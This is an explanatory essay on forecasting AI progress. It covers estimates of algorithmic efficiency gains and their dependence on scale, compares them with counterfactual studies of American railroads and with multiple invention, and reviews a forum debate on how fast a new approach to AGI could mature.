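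He then applied modern training methods while keeping the same data and nearly the same size of network. The error rate fell by about 60%, to about 1.6%. But the modern methods used 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so training in 1989 would have taken about ten days rather than three. Larger gains would have required bigger networks and far more data, which a 1989 workstation could not have handled. Today's methods could therefore have improved the digit reader in 1989, but they would not have been enough to build anything like a modern AI system.

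### Measuring software progress in compute

Counts of solved problems, chess ratings and error rates don't share a scale. The compute-equivalent gain puts them on one, for any chosen level of performance:

compute-equivalent gain = (compute the old method needs) / (compute the new method needs)

If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain at that scale. An improvement that halves the compute needed at every scale has f(C) = 2. For a scale-dependent method, f(C) changes with C, so a gain measured at one scale may not hold at another.

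Hernandez and Brown's main result is that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019, but this figure depends on details of the training. Stopping AlexNet's own training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90 would have reduced its accuracy almost not at all, but would have cut the measured gain to 30-fold. The rate also varied by task. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years.

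Hernandez and Brown also used their result to estimate growth in effective compute, meaning how much compute someone would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018 just by scaling up the methods of 2012. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold by then, and methods had become 25 times more efficient, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. They called this calculation speculative. The factor of 25 came from training networks to AlexNet's level of accuracy, and applying it to vastly larger runs is valid only if the efficiency gain is about the same at both scales.

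The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of published models and inferred that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months. This is a statistical reconstruction, and it is hard to tell whether compute or methods caused a given improvement, because the two improved together and the laboratories with the most compute also tended to have the newest methods. Parker Whitfill later argued that correcting for this could shrink the estimate by about a factor of ten.

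### Taking language models apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models with old and new components and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The figures here are from the revised version of the paper.

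Their first experiments were ablations, in which they replaced parts of a modern model, one at a time, with their older counterparts. The largest single gain was 1.87, from a change in how and where the network rescales its internal signals. A better way of encoding each word's position gave 1.44. Some changes, such as different schedules for the size of the training steps, made almost no difference.

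The separate gains also didn't multiply as expected. Multiplying the individual estimates gives a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as the pre-2017 baseline, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed. Adding rough estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and one further change to the architecture brings the total gain they could find at small scale to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

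To explain the rest, they turned to scale. The baseline was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language models before 2017, which reads text one piece at a time. Its successor, the Transformer, processes a whole passage at once during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. They first subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining loss fell as

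LSTM: C^−0.067  Transformer: C^−0.093

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, it needs an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The gain is the ratio of the two:

f(C) ∝ C / C^0.72 = C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Among the trained models, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. By contrast, removing several of the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed how fast the loss fell with compute, so those gains appear to be about the same at any scale.

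The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, who trained the model Chinchilla, found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the published formulas, without running an experiment, that following the older advice wastes more compute as scale increases. They assumed that developers had followed each recommendation in turn, but it is unclear whether this was true for many models.

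They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Their own total, before rounding, is 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The gap might come from better data, many small improvements they didn't test, or errors in either estimate.

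### How far the extrapolation can bear weight

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers nearly five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope greatly changes the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they also let the loss at small scales change, it ranged from 17 to over two million.

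The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. With more careful tuning, LSTMs might scale better than they did here, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that a two-layer LSTM was no better than their one-layer version, and their Transformer results agree well with other studies.

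The 3,360 figure is therefore little more than a rough order of magnitude. The claim that most of the gain depends on scale is better supported, because the two changes accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations. This share might even be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues counted these as a fixed twofold gain. One other study estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and another a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

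Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on better data, which is a bigger gap in the accounting. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from improvements in data quality, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it. The experiments also leave out changes made after 2023 and the later stages of training that teach models to reason at length before answering. Forethought suspects that these also depend strongly on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, but it knows of no conclusive evidence.

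### Estimates for current models

More recent estimates are higher, partly because they measure capability on tests instead of the ability to predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 tests into a single capability scale, the basis of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They then modelled capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

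where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed groups of models that differ in compute but not in methods, and had enough data for only three, all from Meta's Llama series. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

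The central estimate is 4, 5 or 20, depending on which of the three Llama families it is based on. With statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50, where 1 means that methods didn't improve at all. The calculation also assumes that k is the same for old and new methods, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept the assumption because they didn't have enough data to test it.

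MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives an even higher figure. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten tests and tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach each one between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted more was about 60-fold.

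Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because developers of later models know that the capability is possible and can train on text that earlier models produce. The tests also overstate the ability of newer models, whose developers may have tuned them to score well. Many newer models reason at length, so they need less compute for training but use more for each answer. The rates at individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so a few unusual models can have a large effect.

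Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that two especially inefficient models had driven the result. Scher removed them, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He and Shah made similar predictions for the year to September 2026. Scher predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall about twentyfold, and Shah predicted about thirteenfold.

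| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023, partly extrapolated | 2.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of the most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models' test scores, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

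Each row measures something different, so these figures do not show that progress sped up from 1.7-fold to 60-fold a year. Progress at the frontier is the relevant quantity for forecasting when AGI will first exist, while catch-up progress matters more for how soon other developers could build it afterwards.

### Why the gains cannot simply be multiplied

Effective compute is C × f(C), where C is physical compute and f(C) is the multiplier from software efficiency at that scale. If f is constant, hardware and software contribute separately, and a forecaster can remove one and keep the other. If f grows with C, removing the growth in compute also removes part of the software gain.

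Forethought calculated the size of this effect using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates that ran to 2025. With compute growing as it did, methods became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months. The first gain is about 138 times the second, and this extra factor exists only because better methods were combined with more compute. The usual estimates credit all of it to software, but it would be just as correct to credit it to hardware.

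Modern methods would therefore have helped much less on old machines. In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps twentyfold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would have provided over the same time. The time leap challenge showed a similar pattern, with modern solvers losing much of their advantage on the Pentium III, but the scales are too different for a close comparison.

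A forecast that assumes compute will keep growing as before is less exposed to this problem than one in which compute stalls, because the historical trend already includes the combined effect. In the worked example in the hardware section, methods improved threefold a year and would have taken about ten years to close the gap to AGI if compute stopped growing. Suppose that a factor of 1.6 of that yearly gain came from running known methods at larger scale. Without growth in compute, methods would then improve only about 1.9-fold a year, and closing the gap would take nearly eighteen years.

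The assumed factor of 1.6 is close to an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. This growth comes only from larger training runs and requires no new inventions. The same series of models shows no progress when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

The choice of baseline therefore matters even when compute keeps growing. Cotra defined her requirement by the methods of 2020, when Transformers were already standard, so the gain from replacing LSTMs shouldn't count towards meeting it. Without that gain, Gundlach and colleagues' accounting leaves about a tenfold improvement between 2017 and 2023 (3.7 × 2.6), or roughly 45% a year. This is much closer to the 30% that Cotra assumed than to the 200% in the report card that found her too pessimistic. The 45% estimate omits most of the gains from better data and later stages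 of training, so the true rate is probably higher. But a forecaster can't apply a rate measured against the methods of 2012 to a requirement based on those of 2020.

Scale dependence doesn't always imply slower progress. Forethought points out that if each new level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, much larger machines might allow improvements that no past trend reflects, and researchers could keep finding them for some time after compute stopped growing. Nobody can test this yet. The experiments do give a reason to expect slower software progress if compute stalls, because many past gains grew with the size of the training runs. The most useful evidence would come from larger experiments that train models with several old and new methods at 10²⁰ FLOP or more, and tune the old methods as carefully as the new ones.

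## Judging claims about how technology might have developed otherwise

Larger experiments could test how well old AI designs would have scaled, but no experiment can show what would have happened if nobody had invented the Transformer or founded OpenAI. Economic historians face the same problem with older technologies, and their best-known attempt to solve it is about American railroads.

### American growth without railroads

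Nearly every AI company uses Transformers, but that doesn't show how much worse off they would be without them. Robert Fogel (1962) made the same kind of point about railroads in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*. Most historians in the 1950s thought railroads had been indispensable to American growth, and the traffic figures seemed to prove it. Boats carried six times as much freight as trains in 1851–52, and trains carried five times as much as boats in 1889. Fogel pointed out that such figures show only that trains were cheaper, not how much cheaper. If a Chicago merchant earns nine cents on a bushel of wheat and sending it by train saves him two cents, his profit rises by 22%, so he and all his competitors will switch. Yet the country would save only about $3.3 million a year, at a time when its national product was $12 billion.

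Fogel's solution was to price the next-best alternative. He defined the social saving as

social saving = (cost without railroads − cost with railroads) × quantity shipped

and calculated it for the wheat, corn, beef and pork that went from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890. He kept the quantity and the destinations fixed. In reality people would have adapted, for instance by growing more food near the cities, so he expected the formula to overstate the loss.

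The answer depends on the alternative. Wagons cost about 25 cents per ton-mile and trains less than one cent, so if wagons had been the only other option, doing without railroads would have cost more than a third of national product. But the Midwest's main markets all lay on navigable water, and boats cost less per mile than trains. On freight rates alone, the country would have been $38 million a year better off without the railroads. Fogel added the costs that those rates left out: $6 million for cargo lost on the water, $16 million for moving goods between vessels, $48 million for larger stocks (boats were slow, and the waterways closed for five months a year), $20 million for wagon trips to cities away from the water, and $18 million for waterways that taxpayers had paid for. The net loss was $70 million, or 0.6% of national product, which he described as about 1%.

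To turn a loss into a delay, divide it by the growth rate:

delay ≈ share of income lost / annual growth

Fogel estimated that a loss of 1% would have set the economy back by about three months, which implies growth of 4% a year. For the wagon case he estimated a delay of two decades, more than twice the result of dividing the loss by that growth rate.

People often apply the famous three-month figure too broadly. In a review of Fogel's 1964 book, the economic historian Lance Davis writes that without railroads the income level of 1 January 1890 would have arrived by 31 March. Fogel's figure covered only long-distance trade in farm products. His book also counts the shorter trips from farms to the main markets, where trains had mostly replaced wagons, which brings the loss to 2.7%. *Social Savings* (Leunig 2010) reports that Fogel's highest estimate for all freight was 4.7%, or about fourteen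 months.

### Why later estimates are higher

Fogel had treated farmland more than 40 miles from navigable water as worthless without railroads. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) instead calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. They used these routes to work out each county's "market access", which is higher when a county can trade cheaply with many people. As the railroads spread between 1870 and 1890, farmland gained the most value in the counties whose market access improved most. If the relationship also holds in reverse, removing all the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, an annual loss equal to 3.2% of national product.

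This is only a little above Fogel's 2.7%, but he meant his figure as an upper limit. The two studies disagree more about how well canals could have replaced railroads. Fogel planned 5,000 miles of additional canals, checking the gradients, and thought they would make up for 30% of the loss on local trade. In an earlier version of their paper, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) found that the canals would have offset only 13% of the total loss. Canals could bring most farmland within 40 miles of water, but the railroads were so dense that the average farmer hauled his crop only about ten miles to a station.

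Farmland values don't measure how railroads affected factories. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) found that nineteenth-century manufacturers produced too little, perhaps because they charged high markups or had trouble borrowing. An additional worker or ton of material would have added more value than it cost. Railroads gave manufacturers access to larger markets, so they expanded, and the country gained the difference. Fogel's formula leaves out this gain, so his social saving is not an upper limit on the benefit of railroads.

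| Estimate | Loss in 1890 | Growth rate used | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel, long-distance farm trade | 1% | 4% | 3 months |
| Fogel, all farm trade | 2.7% | 4% | 8 months |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck, farmland | 3.2% | 4% | 10 months |
| Fogel, all freight | 4.7% | 4% | 14 months |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | 5.5% | 2.2% | 2.5 years |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | 27% | 2.2% | 12 years |

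The last two rows leave out the direct saving on transport, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg add Fogel's 2.7% to their 5.5%. They also use the growth rate of manufacturing productivity, which is lower than the growth rate of total income. At Fogel's 4%, the twelve years would shrink to less than seven.

The 5.5% and 27% estimates differ because of a single assumption about population. The 5.5% estimate assumes that the United States without railroads has the same number of people, who are much poorer. The 27% estimate assumes that enough people stay away to keep the rest as well off as they actually were, which leaves the population 66% smaller. The statistical margin on the 27% is only about two percentage points, so it matters far less than the choice of assumption.

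The same method gives a rough estimate for the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that in 2023 an LSTM would have needed 352 times as much compute to match one. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the worked example in the hardware section, the delay is

ln(352) / ln(15) ≈ 2.2 years

This estimate is like Fogel's wagon case because it assumes that nobody would have found anything better than the LSTM. (The LSTM's disadvantage also grows with scale, which would make the delay longer.) A better estimate would have to include the designs that other researchers would have come up with instead, which are the equivalent of Fogel's canals.

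### Inventions with several inventors

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, collected 148 cases of inventors working on the same invention in parallel and concluded that inventions become inevitable once their preconditions exist. In a passage quoted by Kevin Kelly (2010), they suggested that the railroad and electric motors made the electric railroad inevitable, and at least six men claimed to have invented it. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) lists the light bulb, the integrated circuit, the jet engine and the telephone, each of which had at least two inventors working in parallel. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office.

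The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. The second condition is easy to forget, but most arguments about AI laboratories depend on it.

If both conditions hold, removing one inventor delays an invention only until another inventor succeeds. Suppose that each of n independent teams would take an average of T years working alone, and that success is equally likely at any time. The expected wait for the first success is T/n, and removing one team raises it to T/(n − 1). If T is ten years, the wait goes from 2 years to 2.5 with five teams, and from 5 years to 10 with two. But this assumes that the other teams continue as before. If some of them took up the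 problem only because the first team had made it look promising, removing that team also removes them.

Ogburn and Thomas's list can't show how common multiple invention is, because they looked only for cases that had several inventors. The list leaves out inventions with one inventor, as well as inventions that people could have made centuries ago but never did, which leave no record. Some neglected ideas do leave a record. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and almost nobody took notice until other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. This counts as a multiple discovery, but it also shows that an available idea can go unused for 34 years.

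Other gaps in the record make multiple invention look rarer than it is. Researchers who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the work and leave no record of how close they were. Parallel efforts are also harder to find in technology than in science, because two scientific teams can publish side by side and share the credit, while inventors can't, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine.

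Even when several people did invent the same thing independently, their dates may be too far apart to support a precise forecast. Ogburn and Thomas name five claimants to the steamboat, including Claude de Jouffroy, whose boat ran in 1783, and Robert Fulton, who began a commercial service in 1807. Those dates are 24 years apart, so an invention can be inevitable within a generation and still arrive decades later than it might have.

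### Six tests for a counterfactual

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed criteria for judging such arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). In brief, a good counterfactual should:

1. state clearly what changes and what follows from it;
2. connect the two through assumptions that are compatible with each other and with the change;
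3. alter as few known historical facts as possible;
4. agree with well-established theory;
5. agree with well-established statistical patterns;
6. rest on assumptions that also imply something we can check in the real world.

Fogel easily meets the first but has more trouble with the second. He used the water transport rates of 1890, when boats had to compete with trains. Without that competition, boat operators might have charged more. In the 2013 version of their paper, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that this would have increased the loss by 22%. Fogel also suggested that without railroads, engineers might have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied in *Logic and Society* (1978) that any theory of invention good enough to support this claim would probably also imply that somebody would invent the railroad.

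Removing every railroad also makes the third criterion hard to meet, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg tried smaller changes. They estimated that productivity in 1890 would have been 2.6% lower if construction had stopped in 1880, and 15.6% lower if it had stopped in 1860. The later studies best meet the sixth criterion because they tested the link between transport and output on counties that actually gained better access.

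### A world where nobody took AGI seriously

Some people blame early writers on AI risk, such as Yudkowsky, for starting the race to AGI by inspiring the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2025 David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, answered them with a story about a world without those writers or the companies they influenced. Businesses in that world treat language models as dull office software. Models reach the computing scale of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and of GPT-4 in 2026, each about three years later than in reality. Profits then attract billions of dollars, which are spent on better hardware than we had at the same stage. By 2028 that world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. Manheim concludes that a later start would have gained little time and left people much less prepared.

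The story meets the first criterion better than most because it gives dates and levels of capability, but it fails the third. Manheim removes the writers, three leading laboratories, and the later worries of the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. He also has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, license its technology to several other firms. Attitudes to AGI don't explain this licensing, yet it helps supply the chips for the rapid catch-up.

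The second criterion is also a problem. Moravec and Vinge had forecast human-level AI by 1993, and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov made news around the world in 1997. A world in which nobody took AGI seriously would also have to lack all of this. One critic made a similar point when the story appeared, and guessed that without Yudkowsky and his allies AI would have been only six months to a year behind by 2025. The reply was that people wrongly treat technology as predetermined. Solar power, for example, languished for decades without excitement and market pressure. That is a fair use of Merton's second condition, but solar panels were also expensive, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

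Manheim's assumption that somebody would eventually have noticed the benefits of scale can be partly checked. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors fall in a regular way as data and models grow. OpenAI published its better-known scaling laws more than two years later. But Baidu did not go on to build GPT-3. The case supports the assumption, though it suggests that others might have waited years before betting large sums on scale.

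The date of 2028 has the weakest support. Manheim gets it by making his alternative world converge on *AI 2027*, a forecast for our world, rather than by deriving it from the alternative world's conditions. If *AI 2027* is too early, his date has no basis. He says the story isn't evidence, and it is best read as showing that a later start need not mean a slower or safer finish.

### Ten years late at the start, four at the finish

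In a 2023 forum discussion of the same accusation, one participant argued that even if today's leading laboratories had given the world a ten-year head start, a world without them would reach AGI less than four years after ours. In this account, video games would still have created a market for powerful graphics chips. As the chips got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try large neural networks, until one of them persuaded investors to fund the work. Progress would then have been faster than ours because the hardware would already have existed.

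The change and the result are clear, and the argument requires changing less history than Manheim's does. The participant also identifies the assumption it depends on. He concedes that the other world would take as long as ours if most progress had come from a sequence of ideas, each depending on the one before, but he thinks researchers mostly tried many things and kept what the hardware made possible. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest gains depend on scale gives this view some support, though it doesn't show how quickly people would have found those methods.

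He gives no calculation for the 48 months, but we can check the estimate roughly with the figures from the worked example. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, a ten-year wait makes it 16 times cheaper. At fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, this saves about one year. The estimate requires saving at least six years, which takes a factor of 15⁶, or about 11 million. Cheaper chips supply a factor of 16, so the remaining factor of about 700,000 would have to come from methods invented during the wait and budgets that rise faster than ours did.

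Faster growth in spending could account for much of the speedup. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards that cost roughly $1,000 in 2012, and OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A rich company convinced of the potential of large networks from the start could cover that hundred-thousandfold increase in three or four years instead of eleven. So the estimate is possible, but only if somebody is convinced that early. The participant writes that another version of himself would almost certainly have noticed this potential, but he now knows what to look for. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, built one of the world's largest AI clusters in less than two years, which shows how fast a latecomer can spend. But it bought chips designed for AI and relied on methods that its competitors had already proved.

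Others in the discussion estimated the speed-up at around five years, and one gave only a 3% chance that it was more than a decade. None of them worked out an alternative in detail, as Fogel did. That would mean asking which other groups were working on large models, how much money they had and what they would have tried next. Until someone does that, a delay anywhere from several months to several years seems defensible.

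For a forecast made today, what would happen if one of these laboratories stopped now matters more than what would have happened without them in 2010. The delay from losing one now should be much shorter, because several competitors already have the chips and the money and are convinced that scaling works.

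## How long a new approach to AI would take to mature

The companies competing to build AGI are all betting on language models. If language models do not lead to AGI, it will require another approach, and its arrival date will depend on how soon that approach appears and how fast it matures. Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend for a method nobody has identified, so they argue from how long earlier methods took to mature.

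### Seven years from idea to AGI

In October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued in an online forum that the chance of AGI by 2032 is well below 0.1%. Bouchard's main reason was that language models learn inefficiently and cope badly with anything new. Part of the case rested on tests on which models have since improved a great deal, as the next section describes. Bouchard also argued that even if somebody discovered the right approach soon, it would be "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

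Bouchard counted a system as AGI only if it matched people in reliability, adaptability and originality, and learned from as few examples as they do. One reader objected that AI could automate all human labour without learning from so few examples.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, agreed that language models will not become AGI, but he thought seven years might be enough for a successor. He asked Bouchard to imagine someone making a prediction in 2018, when AI could not pass an eighth-grade science test. This person predicts that an approach that hardly anyone takes seriously, and that amounts to a paper or two, will attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers within seven years. They also predict that its products will pass PhD qualifying exams in every field and solve new International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Byrnes thought a reader in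 2018 would have called this extremely unlikely, even though it came true.

OpenAI went from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, but Byrnes chose this example knowing how it had turned out. In 2018 an enthusiast could have made the same prediction about capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had proposed the year before and which never replaced the established designs. Language models show that an enormous change can happen within seven years, but they don't show how often a new approach advances that quickly.

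Bouchard answered with a dilemma. If language models do lead to AGI, they will have taken nine to fourteen years, since they had already taken seven and most people who expected AGI soon thought they needed another two to seven. If they don't, their history shows that AI can progress a lot in seven years, but not that it can reach AGI in that time.

The first half of this is weak. If language models needed nine years, a successor that started with better resources could plausibly need only seven. The second half is sound, because an approach that has not produced AGI can't show how long producing it takes. But Byrnes was claiming only that people's sense of what is "extremely unlikely" in AI is a poor guide. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new approach would need more or less than seven years, and asked what evidence justified going below 10%. Bouchard conceded that the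 answer was an intuition from watching the field.

Even odds that a new approach would produce AGI within seven years are too generous, though. Byrnes said that some developments in AI take less than seven years and some take more, but AGI isn't a typical development. No approach since the 1950s has produced it.

### When the clock starts

Bouchard also offered some longer spans. One is the 41 years from 1970, when backpropagation was new, to AlexNet, which Bouchard dated to 2011 (it appeared in 2012). Backpropagation works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust them all. Another span is the 73 years from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 to 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

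These spans don't end in AGI either, and they measure something different from Byrnes's example. Neural networks were mostly neglected between 1970 and 2012, so those 42 years show how long an idea can stay obscure. The seven years from GPT-1 to GPT-5 show how fast an idea can develop once it has started to work. A successor would have to go through both stages, so the two figures are not competing estimates of the same quantity.

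Byrnes said he and Bouchard agreed that the path from the first obscure paper to superintelligence takes much longer than seven years. He disputed that it takes that long from the *last* obscure paper, after which the approach is too impressive to ignore. Many researchers have worked for years or decades on methods that few people have heard of, and one of those methods might already be the right one. Bouchard replied, "Yeah. Maybe. Who knows?"

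Bouchard's claim about speed rules out AGI by 2032 only if nobody has thought of the right approach yet. If the first paper on that approach came out in 2015, it would be 17 years old by 2032, so reaching AGI by then would not mean getting there within seven years of conception.

Part of the 42-year wait for AlexNet was also a wait for better hardware. Karpathy's digit reader showed that a 1989 workstation could not have handled much bigger networks. This delay may not recur, since a successor that runs well on today's chips would not need new hardware.

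### What LeCun and Sutton expect of their own plans

Bouchard thought a better comparison was how long the inventors of alternative approaches expect them to take. Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", proposes one alternative, in which systems learn a model of how the world works and plan by predicting the results of their actions. In 2024 LeCun said that reaching human-level AI this way would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which puts it at least twelve years after the paper.

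Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, published the Alberta Plan with colleagues in 2022. The plan describes agents that would keep learning from their own experience for as long as they run, whereas a language model normally stops learning when its training ends. In 2024 Sutton gave a 25% chance that people will "understand intelligence" by 2030, eight years after the plan, though he may have meant the theory rather than a working system.

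Bouchard treated both figures as goals and expected the work to take longer. Sutton had said people should aim for 2030 knowing they would probably fail, and LeCun has told people to distrust anyone, including himself, who promises AGI in ten years. Byrnes replied that inventors can also be too pessimistic. For example, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright guessed that powered flight was fifty years away.

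One famous mistake doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common, and researchers with a plan to promote have obvious reasons to be optimistic. But Sutton's estimate is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's. If understanding intelligence meant being able to build AGI, Sutton's 25% would have to be 250 times too high for 0.1% to be right. Dividing it by ten for optimism, and by ten again because having a theory of intelligence is not the same as having built AGI, still leaves 0.25%.

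### What a successor would inherit

Byrnes also argued that researchers now have far more compute, better software and many more experts than in 2018. He thought that with those resources we would have had today's language models years earlier. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay he had published that summer, similarly argues that the next approach could skip much of the work that went into language models. Getting from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took five years, during which companies also had to build huge data centres and train many specialists.

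He named PyTorch and JAX. A researcher writes down a calculation, and either tool works out the derivatives needed for training and runs everything efficiently on AI chips. Bouchard pointed out that PyTorch had been public since January 2017 and JAX since December 2018. GPT-1 apparently used TensorFlow, a similar tool from 2015. Byrnes explained that he meant how much the tools had improved. For example, a feature that PyTorch added in 2023 makes programs run up to twice as fast. He also meant the many other programs that large training runs depend on to save progress, tune settings and monitor results.

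Another participant objected that engineers have tuned these tools for the current approach, and that a different approach would run into different obstacles. The participant argued that nobody in 2020 could have expected the engineering behind web search to make language models fast. Byrnes accepted that only some of the tools would be useful, but thought the comparison partly supported him. Between about 2010 and 2015, engineers working on cloud computing and large databases developed much of today's software for running programs across many machines, and AI researchers later benefited from it.

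How well a tool carries over depends mostly on how much it assumes about the method:

| Tool | What it contributes | Value for a different approach |
|---|---|---|
| Containers, such as Docker | Package a program with everything it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine | Nearly full |
| Orchestration, such as Kubernetes | Assigns containers to many machines and restarts those that fail | Nearly full |
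| PyTorch and JAX | Derivatives and fast calculation on AI chips | High if the method learns by small numerical adjustments, otherwise uncertain |
| Distributed training software | Splits a large model and its data across many chips | High for other large neural networks |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention, the Transformer's central operation | None without attention |

Bouchard accepted that containers would help with almost anything but doubted that PyTorch would be much use outside deep learning. Scientists use JAX for many calculations unrelated to neural networks, which is some evidence against his view. Within deep learning, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* said that several newer designs, including Mamba and xLSTM, have roughly matched the Transformer. Their developers could use much of the existing software. But these designs learn from the same kind of text in much the same way,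 so they show only that the tools carry over to models similar to today's.

Nobody in the exchange had a measurement of how much time the tools save. Byrnes said only that the earlier cloud software had made "more than zero difference". A rough calculation suggests that raw speed is the smaller part. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the worked example in the hardware section, software that doubles the speed of every program saves

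ln(2) / ln(15) ≈ 0.26 years

or about three months. Tools probably matter more because they save researchers' time. Someone with an unusual idea can now test it in an afternoon without writing code for a particular chip.

Software tools are a weak indicator of when AGI will arrive. Companies will keep improving them as long as language models make money, whether a successor is two years away or fifty, so the likelihood ratio of such improvements is close to 1. The tools are more useful for estimating how quickly a successor would develop after people noticed it. A better indicator would be how long small teams take to bring an unfamiliar method up to the level of an established one.

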